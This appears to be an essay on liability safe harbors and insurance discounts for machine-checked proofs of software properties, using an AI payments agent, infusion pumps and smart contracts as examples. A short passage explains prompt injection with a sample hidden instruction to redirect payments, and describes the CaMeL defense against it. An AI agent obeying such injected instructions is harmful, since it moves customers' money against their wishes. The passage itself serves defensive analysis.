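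Immunity from the FTC is fairly mild, because a family whose camera was hacked could still sue the manufacturer. It is also a small reward, since the FTC brings few data-security cases and a first violation usually carries no fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main route to winning refunds for consumers.

### Floors, shields and swords

Two later proposals deal with private lawsuits as well. They are part of a debate that followed the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which called for a law that would make software companies liable for insecure products and shield those that develop software securely. No such law had passed when the administration left office.

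Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* recommends a floor of definite rules about the product, with a safe harbor above it for companies that follow a good process. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) describes the three resulting groups of flaws: easy ones that a vendor should have found and fixed, the hardest ones, which nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and the rest, which courts would handle much as they already handle car accidents and food poisoning.

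The floor is needed because a supplier can follow every recommended practice and still ship an insecure product, according to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter that summarizes Dempsey's paper. Building codes avoid this problem by specifying features of the building. Dempsey would do the same for software, drawing on sources such as MITRE's list, and would make a company liable only if someone exploited the flaw and caused damage. The newsletter also quotes Jeff Williams, an application security veteran, who objects that every type of vulnerability has instances "that range from completely obvious to insanely complex", so it seems unfair to blame a developer for all of them.

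Part of this objection doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof rules out every instance of a flaw, however obscure. Proofs also weaken the case for rewarding a good process. Dempsey would forgive hard-to-find flaws because a diligent vendor might miss them, but fewer flaws count as hard to find when verification is easy. The same is true of Europe's defense for undiscoverable defects.

*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) proposes a "shield" and a "sword". The shield would give automatic immunity for best practices on an official list. The sword would impose automatic liability for listed worst practices, such as shipping a product with an administrator password that nobody can change. Ordinary negligence law would cover everything else. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update both lists every year and could add worst practices in an emergency. The shield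 would apply immediately to code of any age, but companies would have three years to fix old code before the sword applied, or up to five in cases of hardship.

They don't discuss proofs, but their reason for wanting both a shield and a sword matters here. Software companies currently face little liability. Their contracts disclaim it, and under the "economic loss" doctrine courts generally refuse tort claims for financial harm without injury or property damage. A shield alone would protect companies from lawsuits they rarely face. The sword would give them a reason to want the shield by creating some liability. A proof could eventually appear on both lists. Proving the absence of a dangerous flaw might start as a best practice, and shipping the flaw could become a worst practice once the proof cost almost nothing.

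### Who qualifies, and what they must prove

Wood's immunity is for manufacturers, but others would protect more parties. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was planning a security label for connected devices, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked it to protect the manufacturers, sellers and users of labeled products (*US Chamber Comments to FCC on Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things*).

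For the infusion pump, the main candidates for protection are the company that wrote the software and the hospital that runs it. If only the developer is protected, the hospital has less reason to insist on verified software. If only the hospital is protected, the developer has to recover the cost of the proof through its prices. Protecting everyone is simplest, but it would also protect a hospital that had set up the pump in a way that violated the proof's assumptions.

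It might be better to protect each company only if the assumptions it controls are true. The developer would answer for the software file, and the hospital for the labels on the drug bags. Their contract would have to record who controls which assumptions. That would suit the industry because private obligations shape these relationships more than public regulation does, as Tschider observes in a paper on certification safe harbors.

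Volunteers who maintain open-source libraries would gain little from a liability shield because people seldom sue them. Subsidies or tax credits for developers, which Bambauer and Teplinsky also suggest, would help these volunteers more.

Choosing the property is harder. A company that can pick any property may pick a useless one, such as that a pump never exceeds a flow rate it cannot physically reach. If a legislature writes a list of properties into a statute, the list will be out of date within a few years. One of the specific requirements in Bambauer and Teplinsky's shield, checking the type and length of data inputs, is close to something a company can prove. A regulator could publish properties like this for each kind of product and let companies propose additions.

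A safe harbor for proofs could also use a test from the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, or SAFETY Act, which protects companies that sell anti-terrorism products. When the Department of Homeland Security decides whether to protect a product, one criterion is a "substantial likelihood" that nobody would deploy it without protection. The same test would exclude proofs that companies would buy anyway, but it would be difficult to apply because every applicant will say it needs the protection and only the applicant knows its own costs.

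Someone also has to approve the formal specification. If the company does, it can choose one that is easy to satisfy. If a court does after an accident, the company can't know beforehand whether it is protected, which defeats much of the purpose of the safe harbor. A regulator could give more certainty by approving the specification in advance, but it would need people who understand both the formal language and the product. Templates would reduce the work. Experts could carefully review one specification for "total payments never exceed the limit", and hundreds of companies could then fill in their own numbers.

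Companies would lobby over the templates. According to Resilient Cyber, Dempsey expects the industry to press for a weak, broadly worded standard. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (2024) that large firms might instead favor expensive requirements that do little for security, because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. A long list of compulsory but irrelevant proofs would put smaller rivals at that disadvantage, at least until AI made the proofs cheap to produce.

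### What the company gets

If a patient sues the hospital over an overdose that falls within the safe harbor, the form of protection determines how the case goes.

| Protection | Effect on the patient's claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The court dismisses it once the hospital shows that it qualifies | California's SB 813, as of March 2025 |
| Affirmative defense | It fails if the hospital proves at trial that it met the conditions | Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law |
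| Rebuttable presumption | It succeeds only with evidence that overcomes the presumption of care | SB 813, as of May 2025 |
| Damages cap | It can succeed, but the hospital pays no more than a fixed amount | The SAFETY Act |

Immunity saves the company the most in legal fees but is the worst option for the patient. An affirmative defense can also eliminate the claim, but the company may need a long and expensive lawsuit to establish it. A presumption suits proofs fairly well because it lets the patient try to show that one of the proof's assumptions was false. Bambauer and Teplinsky also mention graduated protection, which would increase with the confidence that a safeguard provides. The company could then get more protection for a proof that covered the compiler and the processor than for one that covered only source code.

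The damages cap has received too little attention. Musser (2025) points out that most US proposals focus on defining the standard of care and neglect what happens after a court finds a company liable. Bambauer and Teplinsky, however, consider caps for small businesses, except for software used mainly in critical infrastructure. They argue that companies don't need to face the full cost of the harm they cause, because damages large enough to bankrupt them are probably sufficient.

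Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent a rare disaster if the harm would exceed its assets. Take a start-up with $5 million in assets and a 1% chance a year of causing $50 million of harm. A proof that removed the risk would save society an average of $500,000 a year. But the start-up can lose only $5 million, so avoiding the risk is worth $50,000 a year to it, and it would decline a proof that cost $100,000. A liability cap below $5 million would weaken that incentive further.

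Lawmakers must also decide which harms to cover. A shield limited to harms the proof rules out is worth little because those harms should not occur, but a broad shield can reward a developer for a worthless proof. Bambauer and Teplinsky choose the narrow option, which they call "issue specific" immunity. Software that followed some best practices but not others would get immunity only for the parts that complied.

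A middle option, when a regulator has approved the specification, is to also protect the hospital against the claim that the approved limit was the wrong one. In the accident with the stronger drug, the patient's lawyers would argue that a limit in milliliters was careless because it ignored the concentration. The proof doesn't rule out that accident, so protection against this claim would be worth something to the hospital. But it would leave the patient to bear the harm from the regulator's mistake, which makes the quality of the regulator's review very important.

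### What ends the protection, and who checks

A proof doesn't carry over to an updated file, so the simplest rule is that any update suspends protection until the company supplies a new proof. But a hospital that learned of a security flaw on Friday might then delay the fix to keep its legal protection over the weekend. A short grace period for security fixes would avoid this. An AI model that wrote the first proof can also often repair it quickly after a minor change, which makes the problem smaller.

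Changes to the AI model matter only if the proof depends on the model. A company can replace the model behind a verified gate every week without affecting the proof, but a proof about a neural network no longer applies once the network is retrained.

False assumptions are trickier because the company may not know about them. A strict rule would end the protection as soon as an assumption became false. This would give companies a good reason to check their assumptions, but would make the protection least reliable when they most want it. A lenient rule would end the protection only when the company knew, or should have known, that an assumption was false, so patients would bear the losses that nobody could have foreseen.

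Concealment should end the protection, but companies also need a safe way to admit mistakes. Bambauer and Teplinsky would let developers report vulnerabilities to CISA in confidence and would keep the reports out of lawsuits and enforcement actions. That would also encourage developers to report false assumptions. But it might keep useful evidence from an injured patient, so a legislature could reasonably limit the confidentiality to problems that had not yet hurt anyone.

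The privacy group EPIC opposed any safe harbor from civil lawsuits for devices that carried the FCC's label, because it thought a safe harbor would reduce consumer trust and compliance. It wanted the label program to include periodic recertification and random audits. Random audits would suit proofs well, since a proof's assumptions can become false at any time after approval.

Bambauer and Teplinsky list three ways to do the checking for software in general: evaluation after a breach, self-certification and external testing. They would let companies choose at first, partly because choosing a tougher test would signal confidence in the product. They acknowledge that external testing is expensive and that auditors may not be independent. In their later article, they cite the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program as a warning about cost.

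A safe harbor for proofs could divide the checking into three parts. The company could certify the proof itself, with penalties for lying, since anyone can rerun the proof checker. Experts would need to review the specification once per template. Inspectors would need to check the assumptions where the system runs, and most of the spending should go to this part. California's independent verification organizations could do these inspections if the state approved their methods.

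### A sample rule for a payments agent

For example, an AI agent might pay suppliers on behalf of small businesses. Every payment goes through a gate, and the operator has proved that the gate enforces a daily limit. A safe harbor for this product might read as follows.

1. A company that runs an AI payments agent is liable to its customer for unauthorized payments if it failed to take reasonable care. No contract may waive this liability.
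2. The company qualifies for protection if, before the payment in dispute, it registered a machine-checked proof that its gate never releases more than $10,000 from a customer's account in any 24 hours without the customer's approval. The registration must include the exact software file, the regulator's published specification and every assumption of the proof.
3. If the customer claims that the company should have done more to limit the total its agent could pay out, the court will presume that the company took reasonable care. The customer can rebut this by showing that a registered assumption was false and that the company knew or should have known.
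4. The presumption does not apply to any other claim, such as a claim that the agent paid the wrong person.
5. The protection ends if the company changes the gate without registering a new proof, except that it has 14 days to do so after fixing a security flaw. It also ends if the company conceals a false assumption.

An unauthorized payment causes purely financial harm, and without Clause 1, the economic loss doctrine and the company's contract might leave the customer with no claim. Clause 3 takes the middle option, so it also protects a company against the argument that the approved limit was too high. Clause 4 borrows the idea of issue-specific protection from Bambauer and Teplinsky.

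Suppose that one customer is a furniture importer. During a busy weekend the company starts a second copy of the gate, and each copy keeps its own running total. Criminals who have taken control of the agent send $10,000 through each copy, so $20,000 leaves the importer's account in a day. The proof was meant to rule out this harm. It is still valid, but it assumed that every payment would go through a single gate. The company's engineers made that assumption false, so the importer can rebut the presumption and sue over the $10,000 above the limit.

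If the importer's bank had mistakenly carried out each payment twice, the company probably could not have known. The presumption would stand, and the importer would have to pursue the bank.

A different criminal emails an invoice that looks like one from the importer's regular supplier, but with a new account number. The agent pays $9,600. The gate worked as proved, but the proved property does not cover this harm. The importer claims that the company should have made the agent confirm new bank details before paying. Clause 4 leaves that claim to ordinary negligence law, where the proof does not help the company.

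But suppose the criminal does the same thing every day for ten days and takes $96,000. The importer might also argue that any sensible company would have set a weekly limit. That argument concerns the total, so clause 3 applies, and the importer can't rebut the presumption because every assumption was true. The company wins on this point even if a weekly limit would have been cheap and obvious. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that a safe harbor can turn into a ceiling on the precautions companies take, and here the ceiling costs the importer up to $86,000. The regulator could add a weekly limit to the specification, but it would probably do so only after somebody had lost money.

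American law already has a similar bargain for business bank accounts. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that follows an agreed, "commercially reasonable" security procedure can usually leave the customer with the loss from a fraudulent payment. Courts decide whether a procedure is reasonable, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that a Maine bank's was not. Thieves had taken more than $588,000 from the construction company Patco in about a week, even though the bank's software had flagged the payments as high-risk. With a registered specification, both sides would have known the standard in advance, but it would have been harder for the court to reject a bad standard.

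### Two decades of the SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act is the closest working model because it combines technical approval, required insurance and a limit on liability. It applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security determines which acts count.

A company whose product wins "designation" must buy liability insurance in an amount the department sets. The department can't require more coverage than private insurers reasonably offer at prices that don't distort the price of the product. The required amount also caps the company's total liability for an attack. If the requirement is $25 million and an attack causes $400 million in losses, the victims together can collect about 6% of their losses from the company. They can't win punitive damages, and money they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance, reduces what the company owes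 them.

Capping liability and requiring insurance up to the cap is better for victims than immunity, because an insurer covers the liability that remains. It also partly solves the problem of judgment-proof companies, which lack the assets to pay the damages they owe. For AI, such a rule might require the operator of a verified payments agent to carry $5 million in coverage and cap its liability at that amount.

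A second level, "certification", adds a presumption that the company has a defense normally reserved for government contractors. The claimant can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the company told the department, so an honest but serious mistake in the safety analysis would not be enough. Before certifying a product, the department must determine that it will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. For software, a formal proof could settle whether the product conforms to its specifications, but people would still have to make the other two judgments.

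The Department of Homeland Security approved only six technologies in the program's first sixteen months, from October 2003 to February 2005, and then 68 more in a little over a year. After 15 years the total had passed 1,000, according to HSToday, which cited it as evidence that the program had succeeded in encouraging innovation. The total shows that companies want the protection, but not how many of them would have deployed the same security without it.

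Many of the approvals also now cover things most people wouldn't call technology. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists ten approvals from May and June 2025. Five are security programs for stadiums, an arena and buildings at the World Trade Center site, which can include hiring and training guards. Only one is mainly a software product. The approvals expire after roughly three to seven years, which may suit a stadium but is much too long for a system whose software changes every month.

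The only known court test of the SAFETY Act followed the mass shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, when a gunman in a hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 58 people at a music festival. Thousands of victims threatened to sue MGM over inadequate security. In 2018 MGM sued hundreds of them first and asked federal courts to declare it immune under the Act. MGM's own security had no approval under the Act, and the company relied on the approval of a contractor that had provided security at the festival.

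MGM then settled for up to $800 million (Fortune, *MGM Resorts Reaches Las Vegas Shooting Settlement, Worth Up to $800 million*, 2019) and later dropped its cases. A law firm wrote on JD Supra that this left unresolved the scope of the law and what triggers it. The firm knew of no other company that had used SAFETY Act certification as a defense.

After nearly two decades and more than 1,000 approvals, no court had decided how far the protection went. The law may have given MGM some bargaining power, but the company still agreed to pay a huge sum. A company considering buying a proof to qualify for a new safe harbor would probably put much less value on the promised protection until a court had upheld it. Clear drafting would help, especially on whether a hospital or a payments company can rely on its supplier's approval.

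### Ohio and the other states

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act gives a business an affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach if the business has a written cybersecurity program that conforms to a recognized framework, as the law firm Vorys explains in its *Client Alert*. No agency approves the program in advance. Burgess (2018), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, notes that the law sets no minimum standard and doesn't penalize businesses that stay out. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021. Laws passed in Connecticut in 2021 and Texas in 2025 instead protect qualifying businesses from punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only companies with fewer than 250 employees.

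These laws reward adherence to frameworks such as those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Choi (2025) doubts in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that NIST's frameworks can serve as a legal standard. They are flexible guidance, so two experts can honestly disagree about whether a company has met one. By contrast, there is rarely doubt about whether a company has a proof, but the proof may cover only a small part of what went wrong.

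No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws changed what companies spend on security. This is a serious gap, since the laws are meant to change that spending and Ohio's has been in force since November 2018. The effect may well be small, because the defense covers only tort claims, while customers often sue over breaches under contracts and consumer protection statutes too. A company with customers in many states also has to plan for courts that don't recognize Ohio's defense. And many larger businesses already had a written program because their customers or insurers demanded one, so the law may have rewarded them for what they were already doing.

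## How an insurer would price a proved property

An insurer can reward a proof without waiting for a legislature, but it first has to estimate how much the proof would reduce the claims it pays. Suppose the company that runs an AI payments agent wants liability insurance and has a machine-checked proof that its gate never releases more than $10,000 a day from a customer's account without the customer's approval.

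### From perils to a premium

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure the company and at what price, starts with the perils, the kinds of loss the policy covers. Suppose the policy covers customers' losses when the agent sends money it shouldn't or leaks financial records, but not losses from outages. A proof that the software never crashes might be very useful to customers and still earn no discount, because it mostly prevents losses the insurer wouldn't have paid for.

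The underwriter then estimates how often each kind of claim will occur. A car insurer can estimate this from millions of past claims, but AI agents have no comparable record. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses scenarios for the size of losses because systematic claims histories do not yet exist. It checks whether those sizes are realistic against outside records, such as cyber insurance claims, but does not use these records to estimate how often AI agents cause losses.

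The proved limit mainly reduces severity, the cost of a typical claim. Criminals who took control of the agent might otherwise empty an account holding $1 million, but the limit would hold them to $10,000 a day. If the customer notices within two days, the loss is at most $20,000. That is less than a $25,000 deductible, the part of each loss the company pays itself, so under a policy with that deductible the insurer would pay nothing.

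Suppose the underwriter arrives at these estimates for a year, after subtracting the deductible:

| Cause of the claim | Claims a year | Average cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway payments empty an account | 0.03 | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| The agent pays a fake invoice | 0.5 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Customers' records leak | 0.05 | $500,000 | $25,000 |

Expected claims come to $100,000. Runaway payments make up only about 5% of the claims by number, but 30% of the expected cost.

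The hospital example combined the insurer's expenses and margin in a single loading. Here it helps to separate them, because a proof affects them differently. Let L be expected claims and F the fixed expenses, such as issuing the policy and reviewing the agent. Let R be a loading for uncertainty and correlated loss, and v the share of the premium that goes to commissions, taxes and profit. Then

premium = (L + F + R) / (1 − v).

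If F is $10,000, R is $40,000 and v is 25%, the premium is $150,000 / 0.75, or $200,000.

Insurers add the loading R because their estimates may be wrong and because one bad year can cost far more than the average. R can be large for a new kind of risk. In Nexus Mutual's *The State of Crypto Insurance* (2026), Alessandro Buser, who runs an investment fund that buys cover for crypto losses, complains that underwriters have to apply "large margin-of-safety premiums" to systems this new and complex.

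### Why 30% fewer claims does not mean 30% off

If the proof eliminates claims for runaway payments completely, expected claims fall to $70,000. If the insurer's fixed expenses and loading stay the same, the premium falls to $120,000 / 0.75, or $160,000, which is a 20% discount.

The insurer also has to pay someone to review the specification and the proof's assumptions. If that costs $6,000 a year, the discount shrinks to 16%.

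The underwriter may also see a one-in-five chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false for this customer, which would make runaway payments as likely as before. The proof then saves only $24,000 in expected claims, rather than $30,000. Criminals may also adapt. If those who can no longer empty accounts send more fake invoices, and this adds $15,000 in expected claims, half of the original $30,000 saving disappears.

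The loading can push the discount the other way. One textbook method sets the loading, R, in proportion to the variance of claims, a measure of how far a year's total can stray from the average. If claims are independent and each cause has a fixed cost per claim, each cause adds its frequency times the square of that cost to the variance. Runaway payments add 0.03 × $1,000,000², about 64% of the total. Without them, a loading set this way would fall from $40,000 to about $14,000.

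| What changes once the proof is in place | Premium | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims fall by 30% | $160,000 | 20% |
| The insurer also pays to review the proof | $168,000 | 16% |
| Review, plus a one-in-five chance of a false assumption | $176,000 | 12% |
| Review, plus more fake invoices | $188,000 | 6% |
| Review, plus a lower loading | $133,000 | 33% |
| The policy never covered runaway payments | No change | 0% |

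In general, the discount equals the fall in L plus the fall in R, minus the cost of the review, all divided by L + F + R. With these numbers, the discount exceeds 30% only if the loading falls by more than $21,000. A proof that prevents rare, very expensive losses can lower the loading that much, but one that prevents frequent small losses usually can't, even if it eliminates the same share of expected claims.

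A proof can also reduce uncertainty while barely changing expected claims. Suppose the company proves that no single payment can exceed $250,000. Nearly all fake invoices are smaller than that, so expected claims fall only slightly. But the underwriter no longer has to allow for the payment of a single $5 million invoice, and can justify a smaller loading.

The loading might not fall if the underwriter is mostly worried about correlated loss. The $10,000 limit applies to each customer separately, so if criminals take over the agent of a company with 300 customers, they can steal $3 million in a day without violating the proved property. An insurer would probably want a second limit on the total across all customers. If it insures many companies that use the same gate, one false assumption could affect all of them.

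The discount could also exceed 30% because companies that pay for proofs may be more careful in general, and so have fewer leaks and pay fewer fake invoices too. But buying a proof will become a weaker sign of care as AI makes proofs cheaper, since careless companies will be able to afford them.

### Pricing without a claims history

The most detailed proposal for pricing insurance for AI agents is *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report. Its authors include staff at the insurers QBE and Generali, several AI researchers, and Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance. Its schematic formula multiplies severity, probability, exposure (how much the company uses the agent), and factors for system design, sector and correlated loss, then divides by one minus the profit margin. Because the formula has no separate term for expenses, applying it literally would give a 30% discount for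 a proof that eliminated 30% of expected claims. That discount is too large for an insurer whose expenses don't fall in proportion.

The report proposes estimating the probability of failure by running the agent through simulations of its real work and counting how often it fails. Insurers would use these scores in place of loss data until they have enough claims. Red teaming, in which testers try to break a system, suggests how severe the losses could be. Both methods measure the system the customer uses now. Historical averages would combine very different systems and soon be out of date, since by the report's estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

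This is a sensible way to price fake invoices, because a tester can send the agent 1,000 of them and count how many it pays. It works much worse for rare failures. If the company makes 100,000 payments a year, the table's rate of 0.03 runaway payments a year is about one in 3.3 million payments. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would need about 10 million payments in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that. Even then, the result would hold only if criminals behaved like the simulation. A proof of the limit doesn't depend on sampling, so it is most useful to an underwriter for rare failures, where evaluation scores are the weakest evidence.

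The report also recommends that premiums reflect how a system is built, just as property insurers consider a house's materials and the slope of the land around it. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. The report's discussion of pricing does not mention formal proof by name. The closest example it gives is CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, which is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

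With CaMeL, one model plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone. Another model reads untrusted material, such as an email with an invoice attached, but can't act on it. Ordinary software controls where the information can go. A hidden instruction to "send the money to this account instead" therefore can't change the plan, although a convincing fake invoice may still supply false data. The report contrasts such deterministic guarantees with filters that a creative attacker can get around, and concludes that underwriters "should price the difference". It adds that deterministic controls may suit finance but be excessive in less risky sectors.

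That reasoning extends easily to machine-checked proofs, which can show that the software enforces such a separation for every input. But an insurer would have to avoid counting the benefit twice. If it evaluates the agent with the verified gate in place, the score will already reflect the absence of runaway payments. A discount for the gate's design would then reward the same safeguard again, unless the evaluation was too small to detect the difference.

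Audits are the third source of information in the report's scheme. One standard for them is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer. It covers areas such as security, reliability and data privacy, and combines certification with repeated technical tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors this general approach, with roughly quarterly tests, a full audit every year and frequent revisions to the standard. It also says that a certificate alone can't determine the price, since a certified agent that trades shares for a brokerage is much riskier than one that summarizes documents inside a law firm.

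Fire insurance offers a model for turning such audits into prices. An industry body scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 points for their fire engines, training, water supply and emergency communications, and property insurers charge less where the score is high. The report describes a similar hypothetical composite score for AI agents. A verified gate could earn points, though the report doesn't propose this.

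An audit could also check a proof's assumptions, for example by looking for a second route to the bank account. Some widely recommended safeguards would be fairly easy to specify formally. The report mentions the "rule of two", under which an agent may do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. A company could prove that its permission system never lets an agent do all three.

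### Insurance for a model that gets things wrong

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 through a product called aiSure. According to Munich Re, unexpected errors in a model's everyday use trigger the cover, which suits frequent, fairly small losses. An AI vendor can use it to back a promise to compensate customers if its model performs worse than agreed.

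One of Munich Re's examples is a bank that wants to use AI to value houses before approving mortgages. The bank's existing insurance covers overvaluations by human valuers, but the bank worries about errors by its own models. Munich Re reviews the model, then covers the bank's losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj that the insurer examines how a company built and tested its model, then estimates a probability distribution for the chosen performance metric. The insurer uses this distribution to set the threshold for the guarantee.

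Suppose a model misclassifies 4% of documents in testing and the vendor guarantees an error rate of no more than 5%. If errors are independent and the true rate stays at 4%, a customer with 400 documents a quarter has about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding 5% through bad luck. For a customer with 10,000 documents a quarter, the chance is less than one in a million.

For a large customer, then, the insurer's main risk is that the true rate will change. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two ways it could. The inputs may change, as when the mortgage bank trains its model on city apartments and then starts lending in the countryside. Or the correct answers may change, as when house prices fall and last year's valuation is too high for the same house.

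A proof about the surrounding software would hardly affect this price. The bank could prove that its program never crashes and never outputs a negative valuation, but the model could still overvalue every house by 20%. aiSure covers the kind of error that proofs are currently worst at ruling out. Proofs are better suited to rare, clearly defined disasters, which aiSure is not mainly designed to cover.

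The market for performance cover is growing. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that Mosaic, a specialist insurer, began using aiSure in February 2026 to offer AI vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the company sets the performance threshold separately for each risk, based on the model and the vendor's guarantee. In principle, a vendor could buy similar cover for a guarantee about a proved property. The policy would pay out if the gate ever released too much money, so the insurer would in effect be covering the risk that the proof's assumptions are wrong.

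### Half price for miles the software drives

The American insurer Lemonade takes 50% off the price of every mile a Tesla drives using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the carmaker's driver-assistance system. It doesn't ask for a proof of the software, and bases the discount on Tesla's data, which it says show that miles driven with FSD are twice as safe.

As with the payments company, part of a driver's bill doesn't depend on the risk that the technology reduces. Drivers pay a base rate even when the car is parked, so charging half as much per mile for half the risk doesn't halve the total. Suppose the base rate is $40 a month and each mile costs 6 cents. A driver who covers 1,000 miles a month would pay $100 without FSD and $70 using it the whole way, a saving of 30%. Someone who used it for half of those miles would save 15%.

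The car reports which miles the software drove, so Lemonade doesn't have to rely on the customer's word. According to Claims Journal (2026), Lemonade also considers the software version when setting prices, and it expects to cut them further as Tesla improves the system. An insurer could do the same for proofs if the payments company's servers reported which version of the gate they were running. The insurer would then know when a proof no longer applied, without sending an inspector.

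The evidence for the size of the discount is less convincing. InsideEVs noted at the launch in January 2026 that it was unclear what data Lemonade was using to show that FSD was safer than a human driver. Drivers may also use FSD mainly on easy roads, which would make its miles look safer even if the software didn't improve safety. Electrek reported that Tesla's own insurance arm offered FSD users at most 10% off. The two discounts may apply to different parts of the bill, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that insurers can draw very different conclusions about the same software.

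Still, Lemonade offered a big discount without a long claims history of its own, so a shortage of past claims doesn't fully explain why insurers don't offer discounts for proofs. Lemonade had many potential customers with the same software, data from every mile driven, and a simple message to advertise, none of which an insurer would get from a proof of one company's payment limit.

### Do verified smart contracts pay less?

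If any insurer gave a discount for formal proof, it would probably be one that covers smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Anyone can attack them, a single bug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and victims usually can't reverse the payments. Verification and insurance are therefore both fairly common.

Nexus Mutual, a member-owned alternative to a conventional insurer, has sold cover for smart contracts since 2019 and publishes its pricing method. An advisory board sets an initial price, which then falls by half a percentage point a day toward a target. The target is set by members who manage pools of money and risk losing some of it if claims are high. Each purchase raises the price again. In Nexus Mutual's example, a purchase that uses 15% of a pool's capacity raises the yearly price from 2.5% to 5.5% of the amount covered.

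Verification isn't an input to this formula. It can affect the price if the board or a pool manager thinks it makes claims less likely, but neither has to give credit for it.

The resulting prices can be low. Nexus Mutual's *Lower Price, Same Industry Leading Cover* lists cover for 11 products at 0.11% to 0.81% a year. Covering $1 million cost $6,900 a year for the exchange Curve and $1,100 for savings in the digital currency Dai. Developers had formally verified important parts of Dai years earlier, along with parts of the wallet Safe and the exchange Uniswap v2, which were also among the cheapest to cover.

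Insuring some verified contracts does cost less, but these are also among the oldest and most heavily used contracts. Nexus Mutual attributes the low prices to its actuarial model and to the products being "battle-tested", not to proofs. Isolating the effect of verification would require comparing verified and unverified contracts of similar age, size and purpose. A contract that has held a large sum in public for five years has been exposed to more kinds of failure than most specifications cover, so an underwriter might reasonably give the proof little extra weight.

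Sherlock, which audits smart contracts, ties cover more directly to a code check. It bases the maximum payout on the contract's audit score and its review of the fixes, and covers only the code it has approved, for a limited time. This rewards an audit with more cover, but it isn't a discount for a proof.

Chainscore Labs says that insurers treat formally verified code as a major protection and lower premiums for it, but it names no insurer that does so. No provider of smart-contract cover appears to publish such a discount. Cyber and liability insurers often negotiate prices privately, so some may discount for proofs without advertising it, but there is no public evidence that they do.

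### The $292 million that left through working code

On April 18, 2026, attackers stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a digital token called rsETH. They took it from a bridge, a system that lets people move tokens between blockchains. The bridge holds tokens on one chain and releases them when it receives a message that someone has given up the same number on another.

KelpDAO relied on the messaging company LayerZero to confirm that these messages were genuine. According to LayerZero, the attack began on March 6, when someone tricked one of its developers and gained access to its cloud systems. The attackers then altered two servers that reported blockchain activity, so that they sent false data to LayerZero's verifier but correct data to its monitoring tools. On the day of the theft, the attackers overwhelmed an outside server so that the verifier had to rely on the two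 they controlled. The verifier approved a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 tokens.

The bridge could have required several independent verifiers to agree, but KelpDAO had set it to accept just one. The crypto news site The Defiant reports that LayerZero accuses KelpDAO of reducing the number from two, while KelpDAO says LayerZero approved the setup.

Auditors had reviewed the contract, and it worked as its designers intended. It had no machine-checked proof, as far as the published accounts show, but a proof would probably not have prevented the theft. If KelpDAO had proved that the contract releases tokens only after its chosen verifier approves a message, the theorem would have remained true throughout the attack. But it would have rested on the false assumption that the verifier approved only genuine messages. OpenZeppelin, which sells audits, points out that audits don't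 typically examine how a customer configures outside services or what happens when those services fail.

The theft also fell largely outside the available cover. Nexus Mutual's *KelpDAO & LayerZero* explains that the mutual didn't cover failures of operational security, such as stolen credentials and compromised servers. The mutual also avoided bridges, because one failure could cause more losses than its risk limits allow. That concern was reasonable, since nearly half of the applications using LayerZero at the time depended on a single verifier.

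The attackers deposited stolen tokens as security on Aave, a separate lending service, and borrowed other currency against them, which left Aave facing bad debts. Nexus Mutual's cover for Aave included such debts if the people who had lent money there ended up bearing the loss, but Nexus Mutual had received no claims when it wrote its account. Instead, companies and individuals across the industry pledged about $161 million to make up the shortfall. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Security Breach* (2026) reports that KelpDAO announced the end of its recovery effort about five weeks after the theft.

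The size of a discount for verified code depends partly on which losses the policy covers. Nexus Mutual attributes close to half of the industry's losses since 2016 to operational failures. Suppose that half of a contract's expected losses come from bugs and half from operational failures, and that a proof eliminates 60% of the losses from bugs. Expected claims would fall by 30% on a policy covering both and by 60% on a policy covering only bugs, so an insurer could offer a much bigger discount on the second. But that policy would not cover a theft like KelpDAO's. In the second quarter of 2026, that theft and one other operational failure accounted for about three quarters of the money lost in the incidents Nexus Mutual counted.

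Formal methods might have helped in a different way. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a mathematical model of the whole bridge would have forced the team to list the verifier as something it trusted, and to ask what would happen if attackers compromised it. They could take everything in the bridge, which then held $1.07 billion. The argument is sound, though Runtime Verification sells this kind of modeling and a careful engineer could have noticed the problem without it.

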